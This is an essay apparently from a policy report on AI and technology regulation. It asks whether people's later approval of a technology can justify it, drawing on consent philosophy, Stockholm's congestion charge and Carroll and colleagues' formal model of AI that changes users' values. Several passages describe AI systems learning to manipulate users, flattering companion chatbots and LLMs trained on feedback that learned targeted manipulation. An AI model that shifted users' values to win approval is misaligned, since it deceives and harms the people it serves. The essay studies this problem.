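A surgeon normally needs a patient's consent before operating. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether consent given afterwards can also make an intervention permissible, a question closely related to the third premise. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that later consent could do so when parents restrict their children. He described such restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom, and called that recognition "future-oriented consent".

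Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977. Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979) quotes her conditions. The person must explicitly consent before or after the interference, or be disposed to consent afterwards when asked or after learning some relevant fact. Taken alone, these conditions would let a brainwasher justify an intervention by making the victim consent to it. The exchange between Carter and Van De Veer already included a brainwashing example.

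*A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) defends consent given after the fact by arguing that the usual objections apply just as much to consent given beforehand. One objection, from Van De Veer, is that people keep a right until they give it up, so it is mysterious how consent on Tuesday could remove a right that someone still had on Monday. Chwang answers that consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, which people can do afterward. Van De Veer also objects that lightning might kill the person before they consent, which would make the rightness of the act depend on luck. But luck can also spoil prior consent, for example if someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed.

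Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what happens if a person comes to be grateful for an intervention and later regrets it. A pause trigger faces the same problem if panels vote differently in 2030, 2035 and 2040. Chwang replies that people also waver before an intervention, and that their latest answer does not automatically win. If a patient refuses while sober and agrees the next day while drunk, the refusal counts for more. He mentions Joel Feinberg's proposal to follow the decision the person made most voluntarily, but thinks it too may have counterexamples. Whatever the right rule is, a panel does not have authority merely because it voted first or last.

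Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad about the outcome and still demand payment for the bag. Likewise, people may be glad that a technology exists and still object to how a company introduced it, so a survey should ask about the two separately.

Brainwashing is the hardest case for Chwang. If the victim had an opinion beforehand, Chwang thinks it clearly outweighs the one the brainwasher produced. But children who grow up in a cult never had an earlier opinion, and neither did children who receive an ordinary education. He says we have to tell these cases apart by how the approval came about, and that brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's rational faculties. Beyond that, he admits that he leaves the criterion for a proper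 cause "nebulous".

This gap in the theory matters more as a technology ages. Adults who remember life before smartphones had earlier opinions that researchers could, in principle, have recorded, but people born later had none. After two or three generations, everyone judging the technology will have been born after it arrived, and we can only judge whether their approval should count by what caused it.

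Even properly caused consent would not establish the third premise, because people can waive only their own claims, so a satisfied user cannot consent for a neighbour. Howard makes a similar point with a surprise party for a man called John. John will be glad of the party, although it overshadows the dinner his husband had planned. His approval shows at most that throwing the party is an acceptable way to treat John.

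### Being glad of a bad decision

A person can have good reasons to be glad of a decision, and know all the facts, even though the decision was a mistake. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, gives the example of a fourteen-year-old girl considering whether to have a child. If she has one now, she will love it and will not wish she had waited. But she should wait, because her life would go much better if she did. Her later preference would be reasonable because she would love that particular child, but she has no such child to love when she decides.

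Her gladness looks like a reason because similar reasoning works for beliefs. If you know that you will reasonably believe something next year, when you will be at least as well informed, you arguably ought to believe it now. Harman calls the corresponding principle for preferences "Reflection for Desires" and argues that it is false. Beliefs aim at the truth, which stays the same, but which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom we love and who we have become, and both can change.

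If the girl waited, she would be glad of that too, since she would then love a different child. Asking which choice would make her more glad doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she had the child, she would be passionately glad of it, but if she sensibly decided against it, she would be only mildly glad of her decision. So if a technology's users are devoted to it and its non-users are merely content, that difference doesn't show that the users are better off.

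Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that it is the better one. If she will be glad tomorrow that she worked on her paper tonight, that is normally because working on it is better. She says this evidence can be defeated if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, comes from love or attachment, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last two are likely with technologies that change values. Companion chatbots produce attachment, and people who have used social media since childhood may find it hard to identify with the adults they would have been without it.

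Howard thinks this goes too far, because it would also discard a child's later gratitude for piano lessons, which may shape the child's identity too. She proposes comparing people's attitudes under each option. One of her examples is a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically.

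The clown approved of what his father did, but Howard gives two reasons why his approval does not justify it. Broken legs left him with few options, so his approval may have been a way of coping. And if his father had spared his legs, he would have been glad of that too, with no reason to suspect that he was only coping. In her view, later approval supports an action when people would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted its absence, but not when they would reasonably be glad either way.

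A company that reports 90% satisfaction therefore still needs to show whether similar people without the product feel they are missing something. Howard's point about options is a reason to check, too, whether users still have alternatives. If a town's clubs and cafés closed as social life moved online, residents may be fond of online life because they have adapted to having nowhere else to go.

### Legitimate value change

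The debate so far suggests judging approval by its cause, but leaves open which causes are acceptable. Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) offers a partial answer. It argues that human values can change, that AI systems increasingly affect them, and that only some changes are legitimate. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, not on whether the new values are good. This avoids the circularity of using either the old or the new values to judge themselves.

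Ammann illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love the music. They end up with the same taste, but only his change seems legitimate. Ammann explains that he directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. A third person discovers jazz through a recommendation algorithm and becomes obsessed within weeks. Ammann considers this case mixed because nobody forced the person to watch, but the algorithm served a company's interests and may have exploited compulsive habits.

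Her criterion is cautious. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, and she accepts such losses to avoid worse ones. She also thinks preventing legitimate change can wrong people, so a trigger that always enforced the original judges' values would fail her standard too.

### Four hard cases

A flattering companion chatbot passes the simplest version of this test because users choose to start and can close the app whenever they like. But leaving becomes harder as they grow attached, and the company earns more if they stay. Kirk's experiment showed that people can come to want such a product more while liking it less. Attachment is also one of Harman's defeaters, so the approval of long-term users is weak evidence that the product does them good.

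This does not mean that the product harms its users, and Kirk's trial detected no harm to their emotional health. User approval should therefore have counted neither for nor against a pause, and that evidence should not have triggered one. The regulator should have kept measuring users' health and friendships, and a clear decline in those should have triggered a pause however satisfied the users were.

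The simple criteria give the wrong answer about lessons with a good piano teacher. Some pupils start because their parents make them, they are not free to leave, and the teacher earns money as long as they stay. These facts would count against the lessons under Ammann's criterion, yet few people would dismiss an adult's gratitude for having learned the piano. Ammann names parenting and education as areas where her criterion needs further testing.

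The lessons seem legitimate because they improve the pupil's ability to judge, including the ability to judge the teacher. Someone who has learned to play can recognise bad teaching, explain what is wrong with it and move to another teacher. A flatterer, by contrast, leaves people worse at recognising flattery. Complaints from the first months should not have triggered a pause, because pupils at that stage bear the burden of the lessons and cannot yet appreciate the benefits. The decision should have been left until the pupils who continued could play, and then based on their views and those of the pupils who had given up.

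The contraceptive pill is a harder case because it changed a whole society's morality. Women could stop taking it, and people argued openly about sex and marriage, so in these respects the change looks legitimate. But even people who never used the pill could not opt out of the new expectations. As we saw, the approval of later generations cannot settle whether the change was legitimate.

Some people at the time opposed sex outside marriage because it could lead to unwanted pregnancies. The pill reduced that risk, which weakened this objection by its own standard. Others believed that sex belonged in marriage whatever its consequences, and the pill gave them no new fact that should have changed their minds.

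A trigger should have fired on harms that both sides recognised, not on changes in sexual morality. Early high-dose pills raised the risk of blood clots, for example, which was reason enough to restrict them until there were safer versions. The dispute over sexual morality was about how adults should live, and a safety panel had no special competence to resolve it for them. This answer gives weight to personal freedom, so it isn't neutral, but the alternative was to let the judges of 1960 decide the matter permanently.

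Stockholm's congestion charge offers better data, because researchers measured both opinions and effects. From January to July 2006 drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed into or out of the inner city during the day on weekdays. After the trial the city switched the charge off and held a referendum in September, which the supporters won with 53%. The charge returned permanently in August 2007. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote:

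| Survey | Share in favour, without "don't know" | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% | trial planned |
| 2005 | 34% | shortly before the trial |
| 2006 | 53% | four months into the trial |
| 2007 | 65% | four months after the charge returned |
| 2010 | 67% | charge in force |
| 2011 | 68% | charge in force |

Seeing the charge work does not explain why people came to support it. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth and queues shrank visibly, but Eliasson found that belief in the charge's effect on congestion rose only a little in 2006 and had returned to roughly its 2004 level by 2010 and 2011, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. It also rose from 15% to 53% among the drivers who paid most often, so self-interest does not explain the change either.

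Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, list several possible causes. The benefits may have been larger than people expected, or the inconvenience smaller. People may have become used to the idea of paying for road space, or come to accept what they could not avoid. An earlier experiment supports this last possibility, since participants liked road charges better when the researchers led them to believe the charges were certain to come. If this holds more widely, a company could gain some approval for a technology just by persuading people it is inevitable.

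Another reading is closer to Paul's account. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues, 2009) concludes that personal experience gave people a new understanding of what the charge meant for their own well-being. On this view, they learned something they couldn't have learned from a forecast. Learning and resignation probably both contributed to the shift, but the surveys can't show how much each contributed.

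A trigger based on public opinion in 2005 would have cancelled the trial before anyone had experienced it. That would have been a mistake, because the city could easily reverse the charge and measure its effects. The trigger should have let the trial begin and not fired afterwards, since traffic fell and stayed down, and studies found little harm to shops. The further rise in support from 53% to 68% added little to this evidence, which would have justified keeping the charge even if support had stayed at 53%.

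### What a regulator can check

Four questions about how approval came about recur in these cases: whether anyone deceived the judges, whether the influence bypassed their reasoning, whether the influencer gained from the result, and whether people could leave. A regulator can investigate some of these much better than others.

The influencer's stake is the easiest to check, because contracts and accounts show how a company earns its money, and its instructions to a chatbot exist in writing. A stake alone is weak evidence against the users' approval, since piano teachers also charge for their work. The evidence is stronger if the company earns most from the users who depend on it most, because it then has a reason to produce the attachment that makes their approval unreliable.

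A regulator can also investigate deception if it can compare what a company told people with what the company knew. Misleading emphasis is harder to prove than a lie, since each statement may be true. Carter's condition about learning a relevant fact suggests a further test, in which the regulator tells a random sample of users what the company concealed and asks again whether they approve. A sharp fall in approval would show that it had depended on the concealment, but steady approval would be harder to interpret, because people who are already attached to the technology may forgive almost anything.

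To judge whether users can leave a technology, a regulator can easily check whether they can cancel a subscription and take their data elsewhere. To find out whether they can bear to leave, it could pay a random sample to stop for a month and then ask for their verdict. Stockholm's congestion charge trial did something similar by accident. Börjesson and colleagues report that traffic rebounded almost to its old level as soon as the trial ended, so people voted after experiencing the city with the charge and then without it again. But no such test can show what it would be like to leave a technology that everyone else still uses.

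Chwang's argument depends most on bypassed reasoning, which is also the hardest feature to check. Sharma and colleagues had to separate it from other kinds of influence when they searched conversations with Claude for distorted value judgments. Under their rules, a judgment is not distorted if the AI helps users express values they already held, if users change their values because the AI corrected a factual mistake, or if users engage with the AI's perspective but form their own conclusions. These distinctions are sensible, and a reader with a transcript can often apply them. But the rules only count influence that occurs within the conversation being assessed, so a change that builds up over hundreds of conversations might not appear in any of them.

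Asking people how they changed their minds doesn't solve this. Between the 2005 and 2006 surveys in Stockholm, the share of people who would vote yes rose by 19 percentage points, yet in 2007 only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. People who don't remember changing their minds cannot reliably say what changed them. Any reasons they give may be ones they found later, and even good reasons would not prove that those reasons led them to approve.

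A regulator cannot check whether people would have accepted the change beforehand if they had fully understood it. Checking would require people who have the new knowledge but still hold the old values, and there may be no such people. Philosophers and economists have built formal models for weighing earlier preferences against later ones, but those models require the same information or an assumption in its place.

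The checks are still useful because a regulator can apply them before deciding how much weight to give a favourable verdict. Approval should count for more if people were told the truth, could leave, and would have missed the technology if they had been without it. If approval fails these checks, the regulator should disregard it but not treat it as a sign of harm. People whom a chatbot has flattered into liking it may still be right that it helps them, and a panel would need evidence other than their approval to find out.

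## Formal answers to whose preferences should decide

A regulator who disregards a verdict still needs somebody's values to decide whether to pause. Designers of AI systems have a similar problem, because an AI meant to give people what they want can also change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem mathematically and compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's values the AI should serve. Four of the rules correspond to ways of judging a technology: asking people after exposure, using a pre-exposure baseline or a committed judgment, asking an unexposed control group, and requiring all of these judges to agree.

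### A model of changing values

Researchers often model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process. The world is in a state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and a transition function *T* gives the probability of each next state. A reward function *R* scores how good each step is. The AI follows a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon *H*, the number of steps the AI plans ahead.

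The standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add θ (theta), the person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how they rate an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may rate the same step differently after their cognitive state changes. The AI's actions can change both θ and the state *s*, and the transition function *T* describes how both change.

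In the formulas, θ(*t*) is the person's actual cognitive state at step *t*, and *R*(θ, *t*) is the rating they would give step *t* when in state θ. A person in one state can rate a step they live through in another, as adults do when they judge their own childhood.

θ is a very broad category. Someone who stops offering guests cigarettes after seeing X-rays of diseased lungs has a new θ, and so does someone whom a cult has brainwashed. The model can also represent recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation, but it does not distinguish them.

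### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The original Bob rates doing nothing at +10 and showing him the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates showing him the theories at +100 and doing nothing at −100. If the AI then does nothing for a step, Bob returns to his original self.

Under a rule called real-time reward, the AI scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step and adds up the scores over all steps, written Σ *R*(θ(*t*), *t*). The original Bob rates the first showing at −100, but the changed Bob rates every later one at +100.

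| Steps | Total if the AI never shows the theories | Total if it always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H* and showing the theories earns 100*H* − 200, so changing Bob earns more when *H* is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the person can change once but never change back. If the AI could achieve a higher average rating after the change than the best it could achieve without it, it will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

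They think recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to this rule, because a click records what the user wants at that moment. A regulator that surveyed users' satisfaction every year and added up the results would also come close. Years of approval from users whose values had changed would eventually outweigh any objections they had at the start.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of the person rejects. In another of their examples, the person at first rates doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the influence, the ratings are 25 and 20. Both versions prefer the AI to do nothing. But over two steps, doing nothing earns 10, while influencing the person once and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The influence adds 20 points to every rating without changing what the person prefers, so it is pure recalibration. A regulator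 who adds up scores would reward a company for getting its users to give higher ratings.

Adding up scores also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob knew about the rule, he could rate the first showing at −1,000 to protect himself. The changed Bob could then raise his own ratings, and so on without end.

### When the choice of judge matters

A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every set of preferences θ the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his original self wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while his changed self wants it always to show them, even if he stopped being one. If the same policy were best under all the preferences a person could come to have, nobody would have to choose between those preferences.

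A regulator can use this idea to avoid unnecessary disputes. In the earlier friendship example, exposure lowered the verdict from 6.8 to 4.4. If the trigger had been 4 instead of 6, both verdicts would have led to a pause, and the regulator would not have needed to decide which group was right.

Carroll and colleagues also define a policy as influencing a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths that θ could take, compared with what would have happened if the AI had always done nothing. They use this baseline because people's values change anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute natural drift to the AI. Suppose the weight people give to friendship would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.7 without a technology, but fell to 0.4 with it. The technology's influence is then 0.3, although the total change is 0.4.

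This definition suits a pause trigger because it includes accidental effects, like those of mobile phones, as well as deliberate persuasion.

### Eight rules and a reluctant poet

The philosopher Derek Parfit inspired the hardest example for the rules. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

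| Rule | Values used to judge | What the AI does to Bob | What the AI does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's values at each step | changes him | leaves him alone |
| Final reward | the person's values at the end | changes him | makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | the person's values at the start | leaves him alone | makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | values the person would have had without the AI | leaves him alone | makes him a poet |
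| Constrained real-time reward | values at each step, with no influence allowed | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | current values, looking one step ahead | leaves him alone | makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | one set of values that the designer selects | depends on the selection | depends on the selection |
| Unanimity | all values the person could come to hold | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

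The table assumes that Bob starts as his original self and that the AI acts for at least three steps. Constrained real-time reward protects both men, but it would also forbid a good tutor or therapist from changing anyone's outlook. Myopic reward removes the incentive to change people for later gain, but not the incentive to exploit them now. For example, an AI that looks only one step ahead can still favor clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of the user's trust. Privileged reward works well if the designer selects the right values, but it was supposed to determine which values are right.

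### Asking people afterwards

Final reward uses the formula Σ *R*(θ(*H*), *t*), so it scores every step by the person's last cognitive state, including steps from before the change. A regulator who asks only people exposed to the technology applies the same rule. The rule is attractive because people often know more in hindsight. But it gives Bob's original objections no weight, so the AI would change him even with a horizon of one step, since the changed Bob's +100 exceeds the original Bob's +10.

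Derek's case shows another weakness. The AI encourages him to write until the last step and then stops, so that he returns to his ambitious self in time to look back on his years as a poet with approval. The Derek who hated those years never judges them. A company could similarly influence a verdict by choosing when to hold the survey.

The incentive to manipulate has also appeared in experiments with language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users can learn targeted manipulation to win approval.

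### Holding to the original values

Initial reward, Σ *R*(θ(0), *t*), corresponds to using a pre-exposure baseline or a committed judgment. It protects Bob if the AI learns his values while he is still his original self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the AI will keep showing him the theories, and if he recovered by chance, it would even make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because the changed Bob would say he wants to stay as he is.

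Derek's case is worse, because nobody recorded his values too late or manipulated him beforehand. The AI makes him a poet because he wanted to be one, and it keeps encouraging him even though he now rates each further step at −10. Since the rule ignores his later ratings, the AI would do the same even if he rated each step at −1,000.

One could defend the rule because Derek accepted the risk of unhappiness. Some people knowingly sacrifice happiness for art, and respecting their ambition may mean helping them through bad years. But this defence seems weaker the longer he suffers, and weaker still once he no longer has the ambition his suffering was supposed to serve.

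Original values can also become outdated because conditions change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built on this line of work by modelling whole populations in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's past values and pulls the user towards them. Meanwhile conditions change, and so do the values that would suit them best. When this change is steady, people's values lag behind the best-suited ones by

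(α + λ) / (λ*k*) steps,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and *k* is how fast people learn from their surroundings. With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *k* = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull at all. As λ approaches zero, the lag grows without limit.

A baseline that nobody updates is like a record with λ = 0, though it influences a regulator's decisions rather than people's values. The result supports updating baselines, but it assumes that the best values are those that suit current conditions. If companion chatbots made human friends scarce, the values that suited the new conditions might include caring less about friendship. A panel would have to decide whether adopting them was a healthy adjustment or part of the harm. Tomašev and colleagues do not try to settle this, and say that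 their model makes no prescriptive ethical claims.

### Values that would have changed anyway

Natural shifts reward is a compromise that corresponds to using an unexposed control group. It lets values develop, but only as they would have done without the AI:

Σₜ Σ_θ *P*(θ(*t*) = θ | inaction) × *R*(θ, *t*)

At each step, the AI considers every cognitive state the person might have been in if the AI had done nothing. It weights the rating from each state by that state's probability *P* and adds up the results. If 70% of a population would have kept its old values without the technology and 30% would have moved to new ones, the old values get 70% of the weight.

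This rule protects Bob, who stays his original self if the AI does nothing, but it fails Derek. Left alone, Derek would go on dreaming of being a poet and never find out that he hates it. His untouched values are the same as his initial ones, so the AI again makes him a poet. A group that has never used a technology can be wrong about it in the same way.

Natural shifts reward can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because it would give no weight to anything people could learn only from the technology itself. Stockholm's residents opposed the congestion charge until they had lived with it, and a similar city without a charge might have gone on opposing one.

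Kanwal and Tran (2026, *Constructive Alignment*) think that comparing people to an untouched group helps to limit manipulation, but fails when people's existing values involve harm, as with discrimination, addiction or violence. If a technology made a society less tolerant of domestic violence, for example, the untouched group would be a poor guide to whether the change was good.

### Requiring everyone to agree

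Carroll and colleagues proposed the unanimity rule themselves. Let *EU*(θ, π) be the total rating that a person in state θ would expect policy π to earn. The AI may follow π only if

*EU*(θ, π) ≥ *EU*(θ, inaction) for every θ in Θ.

Every version of the person must therefore find the policy at least as good as having no AI. If several policies pass, the AI rejects any policy for which there is another passing policy that every version finds at least as good and at least one finds better. Carroll and colleagues call the complete rule ParetoUD, after Pareto efficiency in economics and their own term "unambiguous desirability".

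One advantage of the rule is that each version of the person compares the policy with inaction on their own scale, so nobody has to decide whether the changed Bob's +100 means as much as the original Bob's −100. If the person becomes a more generous rater, the comparison stays the same as long as their scores for the policy and for inaction rise equally.

The rule sometimes permits action. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could encourage either. The case is normatively ambiguous because Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher. But every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

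For Bob and Derek, only inaction passes the test. This seems right for them, but under this test a single dissenting version of a person can block any policy, even if the person never becomes that version. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's related test for nudges is less demanding because it requires people to approve only before and after the nudge.

Kanwal and Tran object that the unanimity rule would often recommend inaction in practice. The objection is sound, but their reason for it is not quite right. They say that inaction leaves the person's values unchanged, but in the model, values can drift even when the AI does nothing. Inaction always passes the rule because the rule compares each option with inaction, which cannot be worse than itself.

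They would instead let an AI try to improve people's wellbeing within five limits. It should not set a person's immediate wants and deeper values against each other, and it should keep options open when it is unsure what the person wants. The other three limits are more relevant to a pause trigger:

- People should not strongly regret what happened when they look back from their final values.
- Their values should not move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
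- The AI should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences.

The limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward, because a manipulated person may have no regrets. The limit on factual errors helps because it distinguishes someone who learns about lung disease from someone a company has deceived. The limit on influence would catch large changes even if everyone approved of them, but it would also catch the effects of years of good piano lessons. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline or how much change to permit, so a regulator would still have to use a value judgment to set them.

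### Why the numbers cannot settle it

No refinement of the formulas would remove the need for such judgments, as Carroll and colleagues show with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates the nudge at −100 and doing nothing at +10. After exercising, she is energised and rates nudges at +100 and doing nothing at −100.

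Diana's numbers and the possible changes between her states are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would say the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat them alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. The unanimity rule, for example, stops the AI from influencing Bob, but it also stops the AI from nudging Diana.

A critic could reply that the ratings are unrealistic, because being nudged to exercise is not as bad as being turned into a conspiracy theorist. Accurate ratings might differ between the two cases. But people use rating scales differently and make mistakes about what they want, so quite different cases could still receive similar ratings.

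The difference between Bob and Diana is probably how the AI changes them. Conspiracy theories change Bob by giving him false beliefs, while exercise gives Diana energy and leaves her judgment intact. The ratings do not show this difference, so a regulator still has to check how each person arrived at their rating.

### From an AI's actions to a pause

The four rules give different answers in the friendship example, where a weight *w* on friendship gives a harm of 2 + 6*w* and the trigger fires at 6. Suppose again that natural drift alone would have lowered the weight to 0.7.

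| Values used | Weight on friendship | Verdict | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.4 | 4.4 | no |
| Initial | 0.8 | 6.8 | yes |
| Naturally drifted | 0.7 | 6.2 | yes |
| Unanimity needed to continue | 0.4 to 0.8 | 4.4 to 6.8 | yes |

The control group's answer is sensitive to natural drift. If drift had lowered the weight to 0.65, the answer would have been 5.9 and there would have been no pause.

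Unlike the AI in the model, a panel can only stop a technology or let it continue, and it does not search for ways to change people. A panel that used Derek's initial values would not push him into poetry, but it would fail to stop an app that did. If the panel uses final values, the company has the incentive to change people, because it can prevent a pause by winning over the exposed public. Using initial values removes this incentive, because the company cannot alter those values later.

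Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could also stand for the combined preferences of a society, but those can shift without anyone changing their mind. If older people who remember life before a technology die and younger users replace them, the average verdict on it may soften.

The comparison of the eight rules assumes that the AI already knows how people would rate every outcome and how they would change, so the model leaves out the value of pausing to learn more. Real regulators do not know this, but they can learn from a pause and then reverse it, which limits the harm if the pause was a mistake. If a technology is worth 10 points a year, wrongly refusing it for twenty years loses 200 points, while wrongly pausing it for six months loses only 5, plus any losses from the disruption. The unanimity rule is therefore less paralysing when it is used to justify a short pause than when it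 is used to justify a permanent ban.

Inaction is harder to define once people depend on a technology. In the model, inaction means the AI has no effect, and Bob recovers after a single step without it. A pause would not reopen the clubs and cafés that closed as social life moved online, and it might not restore people's earlier values. Under a unanimity rule, a single group could force a pause if continuing requires everyone's approval, or prevent one if pausing does. The rule is therefore easier to apply before release, when everyone can agree that inaction means life without the technology.

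## Recording values before exposure

In the friendship example, a panel that judges by people's initial values pauses the technology because people gave friendship a weight of 0.8 before exposure. A real panel could use that number only if somebody had asked people at the time and recorded their answers. This record, a pre-exposure baseline, does not bind later judges, but it lets them check whether their standard has changed. People are bad at noticing such changes in themselves. In Stockholm, few residents remembered that they had come to view the congestion charge more favorably.

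### Building the record

Suppose a company plans to launch a companion robot for the home in two years. A regulator wants to be able to halt sales if the robot damages people's friendships, so it needs to learn what people think of such damage before the launch.

The regulator would draw a random sample of the public, including people who would never buy a robot, because they will live among those who do. It would add the officials and experts who may later sit on the panel, because the panel will decide the matter. It would also ask everyone which similar products they already use. *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* warns that patients' standards may have shifted before a study begins, for example because some have lived with an illness longer than others. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for three years may likewise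 have adapted to the robot before using one.

The sample has to be large because individual answers are noisy. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, had 93 patients rate 16 descriptions of fictional patients twice, three to six months apart. The average rating changed by a statistically significant amount for only three descriptions, but many patients gave quite different answers the second time. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, no description scored above 0.55, and nine scored below 0.40.

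Topp and colleagues concluded that such descriptions might be the wrong tool for detecting changed standards. The answers in their data are too noisy for a few ratings to show that one judge's standards have shifted, but averages are more promising. With that much noise, a regulator that questions the same people twice needs about 235 of them for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations. It should start with many more, because some will move, die or lose interest over ten years. If it questions different people each time, it needs about 390 in each survey. Either way, it should run the whole survey twice before the launch to find out how much the answers vary without the technology.

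The survey would begin with ratings of people's own lives, such as how lonely they are and how often they see friends. These questions should come before any descriptions of other lives. In a randomised trial, *Reference bias* found that people rated their own health higher after seeing descriptions of extreme health states.

Trade-offs are the next thing to record. Medical researchers use a questionnaire in which patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among those areas. People who later move points from friendship to convenience may have changed their priorities, and people who name different areas may have changed their idea of a good life. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) identifies two weaknesses. The points must add up to 100, so a fall in one area forces a rise in another. People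 may also leave out an area because they forgot it, or because it has improved and no longer worries them.

The regulator would then describe possible outcomes and ask people to rate the harm from 0 to 10 and say whether they would halt sales. Finally, it would ask for their reasons and definitions, such as who counts as a friend and why. People can't easily supply these later. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 interview studies of patients. In one of them, 57% of transplant patients said that their priorities had changed, and many said that work, money and a tidy home had come to matter less. Yet most gave no clear answer about whether their definition of quality of life had changed.

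The regulator should keep the survey's exact wording, the order of the questions and every individual answer, with copies in several independent archives. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the answers. It should keep some of the outcomes described in the survey secret until the later survey, because a company that knew them could aim its advertising at them.

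### Why scenarios beat statements of values

A pause panel has to decide whether a particular outcome is bad enough to stop sales, and an earlier verdict on a similar outcome bears directly on that. A general statement like "Friendship is important to me" is nearly useless to the panel, because people who give friendship a weight of 0.4 and people who give it 0.8 could both say it sincerely.

General words also hide what people include in them. Schick-Makaroff and colleagues describe a study of men treated for prostate cancer, who readily reported urinary, bowel and sexual problems when an interviewer asked about them. But they tended to leave these out when rating their general health, because they did not regard them as part of health. A regulator that asked only about "health" would have missed the main side effects of the treatment.

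A useful scenario might read: "In five years, the share of people in a town who see a friend every week falls from 70% to 45%. Each household spends an hour less per day on housework." It does not use the word "friendship" or mention a robot. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study, similarly described pain and fatigue without naming a disease, because earlier work suggested that people interpret general descriptions more consistently. Scenarios should also be short. When Topp and colleagues tried descriptions covering eight aspects of health at once, people lost track of the details.

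### Telling a changed world from a changed standard

In the friendship example, any of the three kinds of shift could lower the verdict from 6.8 to 4.4, and so could a real recovery of people's friendships. A small set of scenarios can tell these causes apart. The regulator asks about three fictional towns before the launch and again ten years later:

- Town A has a friendship loss of 8 and a convenience loss of 2, and nobody there talks to robots.
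- Town B has the same losses, but its residents talk to robots every day.
- Town C has a friendship loss of 2 and a convenience loss of 8, and nobody there talks to robots.

| What changed | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before exposure) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Reprioritisation (weight on friendship falls to 0.4) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Recalibration (friendship losses get five eighths of their old score) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
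| Reconceptualisation (talking to robots counts as friendship) | 6.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Real friendships recovered | 6.8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

Each cause affects people's verdicts differently. If they now care less about friendship relative to convenience, Town C will seem worse than before. If they have recalibrated, all three towns will seem better. If their concept of friendship has changed, only their verdict on Town B will change. If they judge the fictional towns as they did before but judge the real town differently, the real town has probably changed.

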